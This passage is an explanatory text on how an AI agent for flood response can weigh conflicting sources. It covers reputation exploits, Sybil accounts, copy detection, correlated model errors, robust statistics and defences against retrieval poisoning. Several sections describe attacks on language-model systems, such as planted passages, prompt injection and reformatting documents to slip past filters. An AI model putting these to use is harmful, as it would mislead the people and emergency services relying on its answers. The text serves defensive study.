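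A source can also earn a good record in order to exploit it. Suppose an account posts 98 correct reports that anyone could have made, such as that it is raining. Its belief score is 98/100, or 0.98. Then it falsely posts that the closed bridge has reopened. Once the agent discovers the lie, the score falls only to 98/101, or 0.97, so the account could do the same again. The 2011 paper on online markets calls this a value-imbalance attack, in which a seller is honest in many small sales and cheats in a few large ones.

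Reputation systems eventually correct themselves. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated electronics suppliers, some of which behaved well for 500,000 transactions and then maliciously for another 500,000. After enough bad transactions, their reputations fell to about the level of suppliers that had been malicious from the start. This may be adequate for a factory that buys components by the thousand, but it is too slow when an attacker needs to deceive the agent only once, for example to send ambulances onto a flooded bridge.

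Attackers can exploit truth discovery by building trust on some questions while giving false answers to others. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun et al., 2021) simulated attacks on systems that average many workers' numerical answers and give more weight to workers who are usually close to the result. The malicious workers answered like everyone else on questions where they had little chance of shifting the result. This raised their weight on the remaining questions, where they gave false values within the range of honest answers. When 20% of the workers were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

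In one test by Fang and colleagues, workers rated the emotion in short texts from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the attack produced an average squared error of 93.69, so the typical shift was a little under 10 points on a 200-point scale. The attackers knew every honest worker's answers. They did less damage when they knew only some of those answers, which is closer to the position of someone who can read the public posts about a flood but not the police log.

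The label's separate grades for each kind of claim help against both attacks, since 98 correct posts about rain then don't increase trust in a source's claims about bridges. The agent can also give little credit for a correct report that it would have expected anyway. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) lists another partial remedy from online markets, a limit on the value of a transaction. Similarly, the flood agent would put a claim on the public map based on the source's good record alone, but would need a second source before rerouting an ambulance.

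The same precautions apply to honest sources. If most of the gauge's 1,196 correct readings date from dry weeks, they are weak evidence of how well it works when the river is full of debris. The agent should therefore count its readings during floods separately, even if that leaves only a dozen.

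## Telling independent confirmation from repetition

Agreement between sources adds evidence only to the extent that the sources are independent. In the earlier example, one caller's report multiplied the odds of a closure by 4.5, which raised the probability from 10% to 33%. If three such callers each see the bridge for themselves, the agent multiplies the odds by 4.5 three times, which raises the probability to 91%. If one caller's report arrives three times, as a phone call, a social post and a line in a news article, the probability should stay at 33%.

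Many cases fall between independent confirmation and repetition. Three callers at the same corner might all mistake a blocked lane for a closure. A common approximation treats m reports as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the sources always err together. With a ρ of 0.5, three reports count as 1.5 independent ones, and the probability is about 51%.

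The three messages could be identical in all these cases. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no rule based only on the reports can, in general, distinguish repetition from independent confirmation. The agent needs something more, such as a record of where the reports originated, a safe assumption about what it doesn't know, or a history of many claims in which copying leaves a pattern.

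### Double counting in sensor networks

Engineers who connect sensors faced this problem long before language models. Suppose a car tracks a van and sends its estimate to a second car, which combines that estimate with its own and sends the result back. If the first car treats the result as new information, it counts its own observations twice, which engineers call double counting or sometimes "data incest". The flood agent would also double-count if the partner agency's digest drew on the county's own public map.

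In *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) simulated two vehicles that tracked a van approaching a junction and exchanged estimates. Merging the estimates as if they were independent worked fairly well at first. But as the same information was counted repeatedly, the merged estimate's calculated uncertainty became so small that new measurements hardly changed the estimate, and it overshot when the van turned.

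Exchanging estimates is only one cause of related errors. Sensors can interfere with each other, and an unpredictable change in what they measure can mislead several agents at once. Two agents that project the river's height an hour ahead will both underestimate it if a storm arrives, even if they have never shared any data.

Covariance intersection, introduced in 1997, merges estimates when nobody knows how closely their errors are related. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, the formula is:

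1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × (ω·x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)·x₂/P₂)

Here x is the merged estimate and P is its variance. The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1, and software usually chooses the value that makes P smallest. Without the two weights, this would be ordinary inverse-variance weighting. Because the weights add to 1, any information that both estimates contain is counted only once. For a quantity with several components, such as a position, P₁ and P₂ become covariance matrices.

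Suppose the two working gauges, which read 4.0 and 4.2 metres with a variance of 0.04 each, send their readings through one data logger that may add the same error to both. If we treated the readings as independent, their combined variance would be 0.02. Covariance intersection gives 1/P = 25ω + 25(1 − ω) = 25, so the variance stays at 0.04 for any ω. With ω at one half, the estimate is still 4.1 metres, but its typical error is 0.2 metres instead of 0.14.

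Forsling and colleagues call an estimate conservative if its stated uncertainty is at least as large as its actual uncertainty. Covariance intersection guarantees a conservative result for any correlation, provided that its inputs are conservative too. A jammed gauge breaks that condition. The bridge gauge stuck at 2.9 metres had a smaller stated variance than the upstream gauge, so choosing the smallest P would set ω to 1, ignore the upstream gauge and give an estimate of 2.9 metres, which is even worse than the weighted average of 3.16.

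The guarantee also makes the result less precise. If the two gauges' errors are unrelated, the stated variance of 0.04 is twice as large as it needs to be. For a single quantity, the method never gives a smaller variance than the better source alone, because the other source might add nothing new. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection is the best possible method of this kind for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, though not necessarily for three or more. The agent can do better only if it knows something about the overlap.

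Provenance records can supply that knowledge. Suppose two estimates each have a variance of 0.04, and both include the same reading from a third gauge, which has a variance of 0.08. The agent can add the information in the two estimates, where information is 1 divided by the variance, and subtract the shared part once. That gives 25 + 25 − 12.5 = 37.5, or a variance of about 0.027. If the agent knows instead that the logger contributes 0.01 of each gauge's variance of 0.04, it can apply the cautious rule to that part alone. This variant, called split covariance intersection, gives a variance of 0.025. Subtraction gets harder over time, because the shared information blends with later unpredictable changes in the river.

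An agent can use inverse covariance intersection when it knows that two estimates overlap because they share information, but not how much they share. The method subtracts an upper limit on the information they could have in common. This brings no gain for a single quantity, but it can for a position. For example, two agents might track a boat drifting on a flooded river, one with a variance of 1 square metre across the river and 16 along it, and the other with the reverse.

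| Method | What the agent assumes about the errors | Merged variance in each direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse-variance weighting | They are unrelated | 0.94 |
| Inverse covariance intersection | They are related only through shared information | 1.06 |
| Covariance intersection | Nothing | 1.88 |

Even the most cautious method of combining the two estimates improves greatly on either one alone, because each is precise where the other is vague. A second feed is therefore more useful if its strengths differ from the first's, especially when nobody knows how independent the two feeds are.

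### Detecting copying from shared mistakes

Websites and news outlets often don't disclose what they have copied. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) infer copying from the answers that sources give. Good sources often agree without copying because a question usually has only one right answer. But it can have many wrong ones, so independent sources seldom make the same mistake, and shared mistakes suggest copying.

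The calculation uses Bayes' rule to test whether one source copies from the other. Suppose independent answers are wrong 20% of the time, a copier copies 80% of its answers, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and make the same mistake on 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.4%.

| Two sources' answers | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
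| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | × 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | × 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | × 0.2 |

If the prior probability of copying is 20%, four shared right answers raise it only to 34%. Two shared mistakes raise it above 99%.

The factor of 40 depends on how many wrong answers are plausible. For a bridge that is either open or closed, a shared mistake multiplies the odds by only about 4. Dong and colleagues also allow for some wrong values being more common than others. Many sources may independently hold the same outdated value, for example, so sharing it is weak evidence of copying. A shared misspelling of an obscure street name would be much stronger evidence.

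When a source appears to copy from another, the method reduces the copier's vote but doesn't remove it, because copiers also contribute answers of their own. In this example, a source that certainly copies from another counts for 0.2 of a vote. The method works in rounds, as other truth discovery methods do, and alternates between finding the copiers and finding the wrong answers.

Dong and colleagues tested this on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for computer science books, and checked the lists for 100 of the books against their covers. A simple vote got 71% of the lists right. Weighting bookstores by accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Ten bookstores each seemed to have more than ten copiers, but a vote among those ten alone got only 58% right, so being widely copied was not a sign of accuracy.

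The method can also flag the wrong sources. In an earlier example, three sources coordinated on false closing times for all four roads, while the police log and the road database gave the true ones. Within each group, the sources agree perfectly. With the settings above, the false times win the first round by 1.93 votes to 1.58, so the software treats them as true and flags the police log and the road database as possibly copying each other's mistakes. But if a person checks two of the four closures, the true times win for the other two by 1.66 votes to 1.24.

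### Copies that don't look like copies

Copies are harder to detect in text because they can be reworded. Syndicated news is the easy case, since many outlets print an agency's story almost unchanged and often credit the agency. Software can group these articles and count each group once, so that a single mistake doesn't look like widespread reporting. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines among then-recent examples of false information and rumours.

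An AI rewrite removes the signs that such software looks for. Bara tested a program that groups similar reports to estimate how many separate origins they have. The number of groups depended on how the reports were written and hardly at all on how many origins they had. Changing how the reports presented their content changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the true number of origins changed it by only 0.04, which could have been chance.

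Comparing extracted claims should work better than comparing wording, because a rewrite tends to keep the facts. If two articles put the bridge on the same wrong road and give the same wrong closing time, they probably have a common origin, even if their wording differs. But a language model may invent details as it rewrites, which would make the copy look more independent.

One person can also run many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Dong and colleagues simulated false sources that tried to outvote 25 others, only five of which were independent. Even 1,000 false sources couldn't change one value if they copied everything from one leader. Six were enough if each copied half its values and picked the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if the leader was accurate on everything except the target value and the others copied 80% of its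 values. Changing five values took more than 700 such sources, but a hoaxer trying to send ambulances to a bridge needs to change only one.

When the agent can't establish where reports came from, it could follow the logic of covariance intersection and count agreeing reports as one. That would protect against a hoaxer with many accounts, but it would also discard real evidence. Ten people who had each seen the police barrier would raise the probability of a closure only to 33%. The agent could keep more of this evidence by estimating ρ from past floods, based on how often callers about the same road were wrong together, and counting agreeing reports as one only in feeds where anyone can create many new accounts.

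### Agents that make the same mistakes

A developer might give the police log to several AI agents and treat their agreement as confirmation. Bara tested this kind of repetition with more than 20,000 model calls on invented documents. When all the reports came from one document but the calculation treated them as independent, the combined estimate's stated range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report and 26.3% with 32. The problem disappeared when the reports came from 16 separate documents.

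Rereading a document can help a little, since a later reading may avoid a mistake made in an earlier one. But the errors in repeated readings had a correlation of about 0.72. By the formula at the start of this section, 32 readings with that correlation are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A copy detector might well flag such models as copiers, and giving their votes less weight would be reasonable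 even though they hadn't copied each other's answers.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People also disagreed about some of the items, but Kohli found that the items' difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

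Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

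Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, up from 1.9. Yet the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time on the main test, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so judges need to be accurate as well as independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates accuracy from independence. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same one is:

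p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept the same 1% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. At those correlations, both models would accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims respectively, so choosing models from different families lowers the shared error by less than one percentage point. The shared error rates they measured were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and a second method reversed the order. They tested 15 open models, so the figures may differ for the leading commercial ones.

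They also propose a check that requires no known answers. The agent asks each model whether the bridge is open and, separately, whether it is closed. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one, and two models that both do this share an error. The check can't detect a shared error if the bridge is closed and both models answer yes to "open" and no to "closed", because each model's answers are consistent with each other.

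Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test missed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The finding rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain, but voting among the models could not have produced correct answers to those problems.

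Voting can fail even when at least one model in the group has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Sometimes the models share poor evidence as well as habits. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that a vote among agents built on different models gained about 1 percentage point over single models, compared with the roughly 9 expected if their errors were independent. When one model failed, the others often failed too, typically because the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Having each agent search separately might fix that, but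 replacing one of the models would not.

Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily help either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed and accepted a rumour that joined true fragments with an unverified connection. Acceptance stayed above 50% with a majority vote and with a judge that could read the original material. The study proposes that agents record which fragments support a conclusion and which connections they added themselves. If the partner agency's agent did this, its digest would show that "bridge reopened" came from one resident seeing one car, and the flood agent could count the post, the news article, the digest and its own note as a single report.

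## Limiting the influence of any one source

Counting each report only once doesn't help if one report has far too much weight. Suppose the county adds a third gauge to the two that read 4.0 and 4.2 metres with a variance of 0.04 each, and an attacker takes control of it. The attacker makes it report 7.0 metres with a stated variance of 0.01. Inverse-variance weighting gives the new gauge a weight of 100, against 25 for each of the others, so the average jumps to 6.03 metres. The stated typical error falls from 0.14 to 0.08 metres, so the agent is more confident in a worse estimate. The median, the middle of the three values, is 4.2 metres.

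An agent can take the median without knowing which gauge is bad, but it has to make an assumption about how many are bad. The same is true of the other methods that limit a single source's influence.

### Estimates that survive a bad minority

Statisticians measure this protection by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that someone must corrupt to push the result as far from the truth as they like. A single corrupted reading can do this to an average, however many uncorrupted readings there are. The median's breakdown point is one half. As long as fewer than half the readings are corrupted, the median stays between the lowest and highest uncorrupted readings, so whoever controls the compromised gauge can only move the result between 4.0 and 4.2 metres.

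This protection disappears if sources can set their own weights. A weighted median based on the claimed variances would give the compromised gauge 100 of the 150 units of weight and return 7.0 metres.

The median also discards some information, so with many uncorrupted readings and normally distributed errors, its variance is about 57% larger than the average's. As a compromise, the agent can use a trimmed mean, dropping the f highest and f lowest readings and averaging the rest. If five gauges read 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.4 and 7.0 metres, the plain average is 4.74, but the trimmed mean with f = 1 is 4.23.

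Keith Marzullo's 1984 method combines intervals instead of single numbers. If at most f of n sources are faulty, the true level must lie in at least n − f of their intervals, so the agent keeps only the values that do. If the agent allows each gauge twice its typical error, the three intervals are 3.6 to 4.4, 3.8 to 4.6 and 6.8 to 7.2 metres. If one gauge may be faulty, the level must lie in at least two of these intervals, which leaves 3.8 to 4.4 metres. Computers use a refined version of this method to set their clocks over a network.

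A common variant is riskier because it returns only the range on which the most sources agree. If the compromised gauge reported 4.3 to 4.5 metres, all three intervals would overlap between 4.3 and 4.4, and the variant would exclude the true level of 4.2. The more cautious rule would return 3.8 to 4.5.

| Method | Sources needed to tolerate f bad ones | Result for the three gauges |
| --- | --- | --- |
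| Inverse-variance average | Cannot tolerate any | 6.03 m |
| Median | 2f + 1 | 4.2 m |
| Trimmed mean, dropping f readings at each end | 2f + 1 | 4.2 m |
| Marzullo's intervals | 2f + 1 | 3.8 to 4.4 m |

With Marzullo's method, a faulty source can still make the result less precise. If the compromised gauge reported 0 to 10 metres, the cautious rule would return 3.6 to 4.6, which is wider than either correct interval. The result can't be wider than every correct interval if fewer than a third of the sources are faulty.

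### When agents have to agree with each other

These bounds assume that a single agent combines the sources. Suppose instead that the county, a hospital and the partner agency each run an agent, and all three must act on the same water level. A compromised partner could report 4.0 metres to the county and 7.0 metres to the hospital. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, in which a participant can behave arbitrarily, including by giving others conflicting information.

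The hospital and the county can't resolve this by comparing the answers they received. If the hospital says the partner told it 7.0, the county can't tell whether the partner gave two different answers or the hospital is misreporting what it heard. No procedure solves this for three participants when one may be faulty, but four participants are enough. In general, the number of participants must be more than three times the number of faulty ones.

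The stricter bound applies when participants have no trusted combiner and can't prove what they received. With digital signatures, the hospital can show the county the partner's signed message, so an honest majority is enough if messages arrive within a known time. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, the stricter bound applies even with signatures, because nobody can distinguish a slow honest participant from a silent faulty one. The flood agent doesn't need the stricter bound to combine its own feeds.

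### Rejecting readings that don't fit

An agent can also test each reading before combining it, which engineers call gating. The two honest gauges together give 4.1 metres with a variance of 0.02. The agent squares the difference between this and the new reading, then divides by the sum of the two variances:

(7.0 − 4.1)² / (0.02 + 0.01) ≈ 280

If errors are normally distributed and the stated variances are correct, 95% of genuine readings score below 3.84, so the agent rejects this one. In this test, claiming high precision makes the attacker's reading more likely to be rejected. To pass at 7.0 metres, the attacker would have to state a variance of about 2.17, which would give the reading so little weight that it moved the average by less than 3 centimetres.

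An attacker can defeat gating by shifting its readings slowly. Suppose the river is steady and the compromised gauge starts at 4.1 metres, then adds 5 centimetres every fifteen minutes. The agent compares each reading with its own previous estimate, to which it gives a variance of 0.02, and averages the readings that pass. The compromised gauge has already pulled that estimate upwards, so its next reading always passes. The other two gauges keep reporting the same level, which falls further and further below the estimate. By the sixteenth round, four hours in, the agent rejects both of them. From then on it follows the compromised gauge alone, which reaches 7.0 metres fourteen and a half hours from the start.

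A rise of 20 centimetres an hour is plausible in a flood, so a limit on the rate of change wouldn't help much. Comparing the gauge with the other two in the same round works better, and would reject it in the seventh round. The median would stay between 4.0 and 4.2 metres throughout.

Gates also reject surprising readings that are true. If a dam fails upstream, the gate will reject the first gauge reading that shows the surge. The agent should therefore flag rejected readings instead of deleting them.

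### Answering from each document separately

Documents, unlike numbers, have no median, and when a model reads several together, one can determine how it interprets the rest. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) found that a single planted passage was enough to reproduce most of the successful poisoning attacks it examined. A defence can limit this by having the model answer separately from each document, or each small group of documents, and then combining the answers. A planted document can then corrupt only the answer from its own group.

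*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with a system called RobustRAG. One version extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the frequent keywords, without access to the documents. In another version, the model predicts the next token from each document separately, and the software adds up the probabilities, so no document can contribute more than 1 to any token's total.

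RobustRAG comes with a certificate, a proof that no planted text could make a particular answer wrong. The simplest case is a vote. Suppose six honest documents support "closed", two support "open" and one is irrelevant, and an attacker adds a tenth document. Whatever that document contains, it can reduce the lead from four votes to three at most, so "closed" is certain to win. When the system combines keywords instead of votes, Xiang and colleagues list every set of keywords the attacker could cause it to keep, and check the answer for each.

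The tests used 100 questions about current events, the small model Mistral-7B and ten passages per question. Without an attack, the keyword version answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for an undefended system. It had certificates for 38% of the questions against one corrupted passage. Under an actual prompt injection attack, it answered 72% correctly, compared with 5% for the undefended system. This is well above 38% because the certificate covers the worst possible text. No certificates remained when five of the ten passages were corrupt. Computing a certificate also requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so it measures how safe the method is on a test set, and the duty officer can't use it to check whether today's answer is safe.

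Keywords lose much of what a longer answer needs. When another model scored short biographies out of 100, the keyword version got 65 and the undefended system got 78.

### Finding the largest consistent group

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids that loss by using the separate answers only to choose documents. The system discards any document from which the model can't answer the question. A smaller model then checks every pair of remaining answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the chosen documents in full.

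The chosen group is exactly the honest documents if the contradiction checker makes no mistakes, the honest documents agree with each other, and fewer than half of all the documents are corrupt. Shen and colleagues also prove that with an imperfect checker, the chance of including a corrupt document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are corrupt and the checker's error rates are low enough.

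That last condition is strict. With ten documents, two of them corrupt, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of honest pairs. The checker the researchers used scored about 91% on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, but those scores cover several kinds of error, so they don't show whether it meets the condition. The method still tolerated checker errors in tests. When the researchers reversed 30% of the checker's verdicts at random, the method answered 62% to 64% of questions correctly under attack.

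More recent methods need fewer calls to the main model because they compare documents as vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every group of three from eight documents and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. This guarantees a limit on how far one planted document can move the combined vector, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The guarantee covers only one planted document because one leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, while two leave only 20, which is less than half.

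In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate model. They then find the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents, and remove documents far from it. They prove that this removes every planted document if planted documents are in the minority and differ enough from the honest ones in that model's representation. The second condition matters in practice, because when four of ten documents were planted, still a minority, the attacker's answer was already more common than the correct one.

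The table gives results for Mistral-7B, with the undefended system's accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Time per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% (69%) | 72% (5%) | 2.8 to 3.7 times undefended |
| ReliabilityRAG, attack on top-ranked document | 70% (64%) | 68% (49%) | 3.6 times undefended |
| ReliabilityRAG, attack on bottom-ranked document | 70% (64%) | 60% (12%) | 3.6 times undefended |
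| PRA-RAG | 60% (61%) | 62% (26%) | 6 seconds, against 27 for RobustRAG |
| RAGSentinel | 69% (71%) | 63% (53%) | 2 times undefended |

The rows don't rank the methods, because the tests differed. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG were tested against prompt injection on questions about current events, while the other two were tested against planted false passages on general questions. Even the same method's score can vary widely between evaluations. Without an attack, RobustRAG scored 71% in its original evaluation but 56% when Shen and colleagues ran it on the same set of questions.

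An agent can also give many wrong answers even when an attack's success rate is low. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini against an attack that, like Korn's, presents the correct answer as outdated. The attacker's answer appeared in at most 3% of cases, yet only 43% to 49% of the answers were correct, down from 49% to 58% without an attack.

### Votes that offer less protection than they seem to

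Having several models read the same documents doesn't have the same effect as separating the documents. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined a document filter, a trust ranking and a vote among models from three companies, which cut the success rate of a standard poisoning attack from 79% to 1%. But when the attacker changed only the formatting of the planted documents, the documents passed the filter and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for an undefended system.

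Mohanty and colleagues expected the ranking and the vote to work until half of the retrieved documents were bad, but on one collection the limit was about 21%. The three models had all read the same planted text, so their agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 even while the attack was succeeding almost every time.

Counting votes by wording can also let a minority win. Honest answers tend to be phrased differently ("the bridge is shut", "police have closed it"), while planted text often produces the same sentence each time. *SMSR* (2026), which studies poisoned memory, ran 15 scenarios and found that this effect changed the outcome in 12 of them. Converting each answer to a verdict (such as open, closed or unknown) before counting removed the effect.

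### When the lone source is right

At 14:11, one minute after the police closed the bridge, their log may be the only feed that shows the closure. Suppose the road database, the news site and two residents' posts still list the bridge as open. A vote would return "open", ReliabilityRAG would choose the four consistent sources, and a filter like RAGSentinel might remove the police entry as an outlier. These methods detect disagreement between sources but can't tell which source is wrong. Their guarantees hold only if the majority of sources are correct as well as honest, so four outdated sources do as much harm as four deliberately false ones.

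One answer is to weight each source's vote by its reliability. With the logarithmic weights introduced earlier, a police log that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.6 and outvotes four sources that are each right 70% of the time, whose combined weight is 3.4. But an attacker who controls the log could then make the agent list a closed bridge as open, even if the other four sources all report it closed.

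Favoring higher-ranked documents protects better against a planted document that ranks low than against one that ranks high. One version of ReliabilityRAG handles 50 documents by repeatedly sampling small groups, with higher-ranked documents more likely to be sampled. A planted document reached the final selection for 61% of questions when it ranked first, but for only 0.8% when it ranked last. RobustRAG, which ignores rank, was better than ReliabilityRAG at keeping the attacker's answer out when the attack targeted the top-ranked document.

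If a rule lets one source override all the others, anyone who compromises that source gains the same power. The developer has to decide where that risk is acceptable, which can depend on the kind of claim. The police log could override other feeds on official closures, because the police decide those, but it should not override them on the water level.

The agent can also keep the minority report visible. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect several well-supported groups of documents and present each view, or ask the user a question. The flood agent might write, "Four feeds list the bridge as open, but the police log recorded a closure at 14:10." It could also stop sending ambulances over the bridge until someone checks, since a needless detour usually does less harm than driving onto a flooded bridge. However, showing minority reports lets a hoaxer get a false claim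 in front of the duty officer, so the agent still has to choose which ones deserve attention.

Collecting more evidence may settle the question. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model produce a candidate answer from each document, then run a new search for each candidate that excludes the documents already used. "Closed" therefore gets its own search even if only one document supports it. But the new documents come from the same collection, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these documents may be poisoned too.

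Mohanty and colleagues add that searching again helps only if the agent's trust ranking is sound, because the agent uses that ranking to decide what to discard. Unlike a system that can only search documents, the flood agent can also look at a camera picture taken after 14:10 or ask the duty officer to phone the police dispatcher.

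## How language models judge sources

The weighting and voting rules described so far run in ordinary software, but many agents use none of them. They put the police log, the news article and the social posts into one prompt and let the language model decide which to believe. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating two ways this can fail. A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or it may judge correctly and then not use that judgement in its answer. For example, an agent could rate the police log above an anonymous post when asked, but still rely on the post in its briefing.

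### Which sources models prefer

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on contradictions between invented sources. Each model read two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. It couldn't know the answer from training because the subjects didn't exist. The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, since models tend to favour one position.

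All the models preferred a value with a source to one marked as having no source. Overall, they preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individual people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual source. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

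That order is a reasonable default, but it would be wrong when the resident is standing at the bridge and the newspaper is relying on an old press release. Schuster and colleagues describe what models do and don't claim that models should do it.

Researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the model's stated preference had the same direction as its behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preference had the opposite direction. A developer therefore can't find out how an agent will treat its sources just by asking it to rate them. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found a smaller gap between models' ratings and their behaviour. Models rated an answer 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt named them as its author, but they corrected every wrong answer in the comparison,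 whoever the prompt named.

### Repetition can reverse the order

To test how firm the preference was, Schuster and colleagues paired a value from one government agency with a conflicting value from social media users, which they presented in three ways.

| How the users' value appeared | Average change in preference |
| --- | --- |
| Two identical tables, from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from one user | 30.0 points |
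| One table, naming two users | 6.2 points |

When the social media value appeared in two tables, every model switched to it, even if both tables came from the same user. When it appeared in only one table, the models kept the government's value, although two users supported the social media value. This is nearly the reverse of how an agent should treat confirmation. The weakness would make the flood agent more likely to believe the false report that the bridge had reopened, which reached it through four feeds.

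Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers therefore trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. They kept an unchanged copy as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to minimise:

0.2 × D(teacher on original, student on original) + 0.8 × D(teacher on original, student on repeated)

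D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second makes it treat a prompt with a repeated table the way it treats the original prompt.

The training examples used newspapers and people as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed table by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources over unattributed ones. Deleting exact duplicates before the flood agent's model reads them would take less work than training, but it wouldn't catch paraphrases. It is unclear how far these results apply to models that reason before answering, because the test allowed only an immediate choice.

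### Rating authority

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tests the rating step by itself. It defines the authority of 10,000 web domains by PageRank, a score that is high when other high-scoring pages link to a site. It defines the authority of 22,000 basketball players, films and songs by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page on each. Both measure prominence, so a model can do well on the benchmark without knowing which sources are accurate.

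Five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters judged the items one at a time, in pairs or in lists. For pairs and lists, the models either put the items in order or gave each one a score. The table shows how closely the largest model, Qwen3-32B, matched the PageRank order of domains. A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Question | Domain name only | With text from the page |
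| --- | --- | --- |
| Score one domain | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Choose between two | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Score two together | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Rank a list | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Score a list | 0.74 | 0.63 |

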